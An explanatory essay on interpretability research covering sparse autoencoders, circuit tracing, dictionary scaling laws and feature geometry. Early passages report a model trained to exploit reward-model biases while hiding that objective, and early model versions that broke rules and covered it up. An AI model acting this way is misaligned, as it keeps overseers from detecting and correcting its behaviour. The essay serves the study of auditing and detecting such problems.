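Anthropic's auditing game is the most realistic test of whether people can discover problems in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues used invented documents to train a version of Claude that exploited supposed biases of reward models (which score a chatbot's answers during training) and hid that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with it.

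Three teams had the model's training data and weights, and the weights let them use SAEs. All three found the hidden objective, while the fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. The SAEs helped to connect the model's odd behaviour with its origin, because latents that were active during the behaviour also fired on the invented documents. But no team had the SAEs without the data, and searching the data for "reward model" can find the same documents. The game therefore shows that access to a model's internals and data helps, but not how much the SAEs contributed. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' similar experiment with AI agents, SAEs did not reliably help.

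Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI have a stronger case in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They studied why a model trained to give bad advice in one area, such as car maintenance, may start to behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared the activity of latents before and after this training and found that a "toxic persona" latent had become much more active. Strengthening it in the original model caused similar misbehaviour, and suppressing it in the retrained model reduced the misbehaviour. The researchers had not chosen this latent in advance, and these interventions could have shown that its label was wrong.

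Anthropic has also used latents in the system cards it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes episodes in training when the model worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing another, with growing signs of distress. Latents related to panic and frustration were active at these moments. These activations added little, since the model's written reasoning was already full of exclamations, and a latent for panic could be responding to them.

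The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) gives a more informative example, in which early versions of the model sometimes broke rules and covered it up. Their written reasoning did not always make clear whether they knew what they were doing. Latents related to concealment and to avoiding suspicion were active during these episodes, and Anthropic took this as evidence that the models did know. That inference depends on what the labels mean, because a latent labelled as concealment may fire whenever concealment is the topic, including when a model reads about someone else concealing something.

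Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat either analysis, because the company has not released the models' weights or the dictionaries. An outside tester with access to the model can look for more examples of the behaviour, so the behaviour is easier to confirm than the explanation. For the explanation, readers have to rely on the company's choice of latents, its labels and its account of which other latents were active.

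### The pragmatic and the ambitious camps

Smith and colleagues announced with their results that Google DeepMind's team would give SAE research a lower priority. They stressed that several problems together had led to the decision. Other groups had reported poor results for steering models and removing dangerous knowledge from them, absorption and missing features had proved hard to fix, and the successes were few and mostly on simple concepts. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it should not be so difficult to find tasks on which they beat the alternatives.

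On 1 December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues from the same team made this a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They dropped the goal of reverse-engineering networks completely. They now start from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest method first. A researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves would first read its reasoning and change the prompt, and would use a dictionary only if that failed.

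Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thinks that people who understand why a network does something can predict whether the same will happen in a new situation or a more powerful model, while a method that works today without that understanding may fail unexpectedly. He also thinks the ambitious programme provides feedback, because researchers can measure whether the circuits they find are getting simpler and more faithful to the network.

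The linear probe in Google DeepMind's experiment is a fair test of Gao's argument. Nobody knows exactly what its direction represents, yet it worked better on new datasets and new jailbreaks than the supposedly more meaningful latents. The experiment did not test another kind of novelty, a future model that deliberately hides its intentions. Gao's argument also gives catalogues little support, because his best evidence comes from small networks that need no separate dictionary. His colleagues trained these networks with most of their weights set to zero so that the circuits are easier to isolate.

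Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its largest set of dictionaries, eighteen days after Nanda and colleagues published their post. The release is compatible with the post, since Smith and colleagues had said they would keep SAEs in their toolkit and were particularly hopeful about using them to investigate puzzling failures.

Of the three tasks, a catalogue has an advantage only in discovery. A linear probe is usually at least as good at detecting a known property and needs far less computation, and prompting works better for steering. When researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, a catalogue quickly provides candidates they might not have thought of, but each candidate still needs a separate test.

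## Whether the catalogues have led to mechanisms or general laws

Each candidate in a catalogue is a single latent. If the catalogues are a basis for theory, researchers should be able to assemble these latents into mechanisms and later find laws that hold for many networks. The most serious attempt to find mechanisms began in March 2025, when Anthropic published a method for tracing how latents combine to produce one word of a model's output.

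### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The estimate of the MLP output at layer n is

ŷₙ = D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + Dₙaₙ,

where a₁ lists the values of the latents at layer 1, and D₁ holds the directions that those latents add at layer n. A concept that persists through ten layers can then have one latent instead of ten. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, has 30 million latents.

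The researchers replaced the model's MLP sublayers with the transcoder, but this replacement model often gives different answers from the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement with the best transcoder produced the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded very easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add a fixed error term at each point to restore what the transcoder missed, so that the outputs match exactly.

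They also hold attention fixed. An attention head fetches information from earlier tokens, and how much it takes from each depends on the activations in a complicated way. If the researchers record these amounts on one prompt and keep them constant, along with the factors that rescale the activations, only multiplication and addition remain between one latent and the next. The effect of a latent s on a later latent t is then

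A = a × w,

where a is the value of s and w is the strength of all the direct paths from s to t. The effects on a latent add up, and it fires if the total exceeds its threshold. Suppose a latent with a threshold of 2 receives 1.8 from a "Texas" latent, 1.1 from a "capital" latent and −0.4 from an error term. The total is 2.5, so it fires, and "Texas" contributed most.

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between nodes, which are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. People then read the passages for the remaining latents, label them, and group the ones that do the same job on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried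 to automate the grouping, but none of their methods produced all the groups they needed.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of latents in the original model and check whether the other latents and the output change as the graph implies.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

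Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

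In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model name a capital. This group and the Texas latents together promote "Austin". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

When the researchers suppressed the Dallas latents in the original model, the Texas latents became less active, the group for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

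The researchers also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California latents were active. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", as the graph had predicted. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer. Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention. For this one prompt, the researchers therefore have a connected, testable account, which a list of latents doesn't provide.

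### How often the graphs succeed

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases "existence proofs" and a biased sample, and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Error terms are one reason for the failures. The average reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent for Haiku's largest transcoder and 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's. Nobody can trace what causes an error term, even though it can influence latents. In one example graph, latents and tokens account for 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes, but only 61 per cent of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt. Gaps accumulate along a path, so if 80 per cent of the input is traceable at each step, only 64 per cent is traceable after two steps.

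The errors are worst on unusual text. When a user wrote a request for malware in scrambled capital letters, the model refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal. An inspector would particularly want to understand prompts like this.

Fixed attention causes a different kind of failure, in which a graph shows which information the model retrieved but not why. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct.

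A larger dictionary doesn't solve these problems and may add others. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Latents became less general as the dictionary grew, although their automated interpretability scores improved. The graphs predicted the effect of removing one latent on another fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But after an intervention, the replacement model and the original diverged from layer to layer, and larger dictionaries didn't reduce the divergence.

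Other researchers can now use the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for open models and a site on Neuronpedia for exploring the graphs, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers software for training cross-layer transcoders. Training these transcoders still takes a lot of computing resources, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

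Work in 2026 has also extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that accepts images, with an ordinary transcoder for each layer. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to FLUX.1, an image generator, and reports that transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs at least as accurately as SAEs with the same number of active latents, so using transcoders to trace circuits there does not reduce accuracy. But the work on Gemma still relies on human experts for the slowest step, deriving the final circuit from each graph.

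### Scaling laws for dictionaries

A mechanism for one prompt is not a law. The best-established regularities concern the dictionaries themselves. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2024 that an SAE's reconstruction error falls with the number of latents N roughly as

E(N) = aN⁻ᵇ + c,

where a, b and c depend on the model and on how many latents may be active. If c were zero, every doubling of N would cut the error by the same percentage. With a positive c the cuts shrink, as they did in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries.

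Researchers found this law by training many dictionaries, without needing to read the entries. It predicts how well the next, larger dictionary will reconstruct activations, which helps developers plan a training run. Researchers can learn much less about the network from it, because a single feature can produce the same pattern. In the time-of-day example, where N evenly spaced latents cover a circle, the largest error is about (π/N)² of the squared length, so a network with one feature produces a power law with b = 2. In 2025 Eric Michaud and colleagues used a mathematical model to show that curved features could take up many latents in this way, so that a dictionary would find far fewer features than it has latents.

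Another regularity came from surveying entries. Anthropic's researchers checked whether their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with each one's frequency in the training data. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working latents, that is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens.

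This finding leads to a new prediction that a dictionary should need around a billion working latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues offers a reason, since it also implies that dictionaries recover common features first. But the rule describes what an SAE learns from a body of text, and it would help someone plan a catalogue even if it explained nothing about how the network computes.

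### Circles, spirals and the tree of life

The circle of weekdays is the best example of a discovery about a network that came from a survey. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues grouped the latents of a GPT-2 dictionary by the similarity of their directions. A program then scored each group for shapes that don't break down into separate one-dimensional features, and the groups for weekdays, months and years scored highly. The researchers then found circles for weekdays and months in two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and tested them on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Changing an activation's position on the circle changed the answer. The survey led to an experiment on models it hadn't covered, but it used the latents' directions and needed no stored labels.

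Most other findings about geometry came from single cases. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied how language models represent whole numbers and found a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Some of its dimensions track a number's size, and others track its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar division using latents. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of latents estimates the size of the sum and another works out its last digit. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed only the last digit of the model's answer, from 95 to 98.

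The addition graph also led to a small general result. Some latents fire when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and at first it is unclear why the model doesn't detect the sum directly. Suppose a latent adds a contribution u from the first number and v from the second, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. A detector for "the sum is 5" has to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

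If both brackets on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the latent also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. So no such latent can detect a sum in one step, and the model needs an intermediate stage. This argument holds for any unit that adds its inputs and applies a threshold. It explains why a kind of latent exists instead of just describing it. The researchers needed one well-understood case to find this argument.

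Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) describes a more complicated shape. The researchers averaged the DNA model's activations for each of more than 2,400 bacterial species and compared the distances between species with their known evolutionary distances. The species lie on a curved surface, and distance along it is proportional to evolutionary distance for all but the most remote pairs. They also trained a ten-dimensional map to reproduce the evolutionary distances. Its distances had a correlation of 0.98 with the evolutionary ones for the species used in training and about 0.9 for branches of the tree held out of training, so the map could place unfamiliar groups reasonably well.

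They found this surface without a dictionary, by starting from a tree that biologists already had, and they consider SAEs poor at capturing such shapes. A law of feature geometry would let researchers predict which shape a network will form. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will provide laws of this kind.

### Matches between models

Only a survey can show what share of one model's features recur in another. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that 1 to 5 per cent consistently responded to the same inputs across models. That year Junxuan Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer and on a Mamba model, which has no attention, and reported that most features were similar. In Peng and colleagues' embedding models, about 8 per cent of latents matched. The three studies used different standards,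 so the wide range of results is hard to interpret.

These studies all compared activity instead of labels. They support the idea of universality from *Zoom In* better than a handful of curve detectors could, but so far they mostly provide counts. A law would let researchers predict which latents a new model will share with older ones before training a dictionary for it. Lindsey and colleagues report one possible trend, that Haiku represents concepts independently of language more often than a smaller model does, but two models are too few to establish it.

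### A claim about how models are organised

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make the boldest general claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic introduced on 6 July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models* (2026). They argue that language models have a small set of representations with a function similar to that of the shared workspace in global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience. According to the theory, most of the brain's processes run separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

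Their main method uses no trained dictionary. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation h would alter the final-layer activation at the same token and later ones, and average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying J by the matrix that turns final activations into output scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider", for instance, on average makes the model more likely to write "spider" now or later. The researchers then describe an activation as a sum of up to about 25 of these directions. This is still a dictionary in the mathematical sense, but the vocabulary fixes its entries and supplies their labels. A supporting check found that only a small fraction of SAE latents align with these directions.

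Gurnee and colleagues tested the directions by swapping them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When they swapped the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the completion changed to "6". Across 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5.

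Other experiments suggest that the model depends on these representations for some tasks but not others. After a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

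The account also led to a new training method. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, changing what it would say if interrupted should change its behaviour even when nobody interrupts it. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and removing the newly added representations largely reversed the improvement. Few findings in this field have led to such a specific prediction, and this one didn't come from a catalogue of latents.

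The evidence comes from one company's models, and the researchers say their directions capture the workspace only approximately. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the claim from a neuroscientific perspective in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, whose paper was still changing, partly in response to the exchange. Their commentary is useful scrutiny but not an independent replication.

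### Two mechanisms from small networks

Researchers explained induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, without any feature dictionary. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Anthropic's attribution graph for such a prompt shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next word. In 2021 the company's researchers had already worked out the rest from the weights of small models with two attention layers and no MLPs:

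1. A head in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Sally" carries the information that it followed "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", a head in the next layer attends to tokens whose record matches "Aunt".
3. That head finds "Sally" and raises its probability as the next word.

Induction heads need two layers, so ordinary one-layer models shouldn't have them. Catherine Olsson and colleagues confirmed this in 2022. Larger models developed induction heads during a short period early in training, and in the same period they abruptly became better at using earlier text. One-layer models showed no such abrupt improvement, but one did when the researchers changed the architecture so that a single layer could implement the mechanism.

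The network that learned modular addition is an even simpler case. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 113. It places the numbers on circles, as in the clock example, and scores each possible answer c by a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. But with k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so the network combines several values of k, each of which gives high scores to different wrong answers. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Nanda and colleagues used the formula to derive measures showing that the circular method had been forming gradually before this apparently sudden change.

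Both studies used small networks and tasks with exact answers, and the researchers could inspect the relevant weights directly. A large model doesn't offer these advantages. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later showed that the modular addition result isn't a universal law, since similar networks with slightly different settings may learn another algorithm.

### What a million labels contributed

These discoveries depended little on automated labels. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes used them as a starting point for their graphs, but generally found human labels more reliable. Human labels could also be wrong. The team first labelled one latent as representing sums that end in 5, then checked its activity on a full grid of two-digit sums and found that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

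There is a stronger case that the dictionary itself led to a mechanism, and the strongest example is a rhyming task. The language model Haiku had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The researchers expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the line. Instead, the graph led them to latents for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break, before the second line began. They would have missed this if they had studied only the rhyming word. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a different line that ended in "habit".

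Lindsey and colleagues argue that guessing a mechanism is often harder than testing it, so a tool that suggests mechanisms is worth the initial effort. When a graph works, a trained reader can spot the key parts within ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in an hour or two. The researchers say many results surprised them but acknowledge that they didn't record their expectations beforehand.

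Defenders of targeted studies can reply that methods requiring less computation often find the same mechanisms. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already identified many of the addition rules from ordinary neurons. In 2026 Gurnee and colleagues also used their vocabulary directions to find planned rhymes. In one couplet, swapping the direction for "fight" with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". If researchers can identify such mechanisms without training millions of latents, the catalogue may not have been the best way to find them.

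But by then the researchers knew from the earlier graphs that models plan rhymes, so the later success doesn't show that they would have thought to look for planning without the graphs. The vocabulary directions also account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations and cover only concepts that fit in a single token. The rest includes the processing that lets a model continue a Spanish passage in Spanish after the swap. The vocabulary has no labels for that processing, so breaking it into parts still requires a method that learns the parts from the activations.
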